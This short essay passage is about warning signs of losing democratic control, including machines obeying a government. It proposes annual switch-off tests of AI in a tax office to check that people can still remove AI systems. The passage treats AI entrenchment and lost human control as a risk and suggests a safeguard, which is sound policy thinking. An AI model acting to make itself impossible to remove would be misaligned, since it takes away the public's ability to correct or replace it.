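No single sign is conclusive. Norway could pay for its government out of savings for years and still be a democracy. Several signs in the right-hand column at once would be much more worrying, especially if they included machines' obedience to the government, because the government could then block attempts to fix the rest.

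It is also easy to mistake a power that people haven't used for one they have lost. Voters may leave an AI system in place because they like it, and the only reliable way to find out whether they could still remove it is to try. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate whether banks would survive a sudden shock. Governments could similarly switch off the AI in one tax office for a week each year and see whether people still got their refunds. If this kept getting harder, they would have a warning while the staff still remembered how to do the work.
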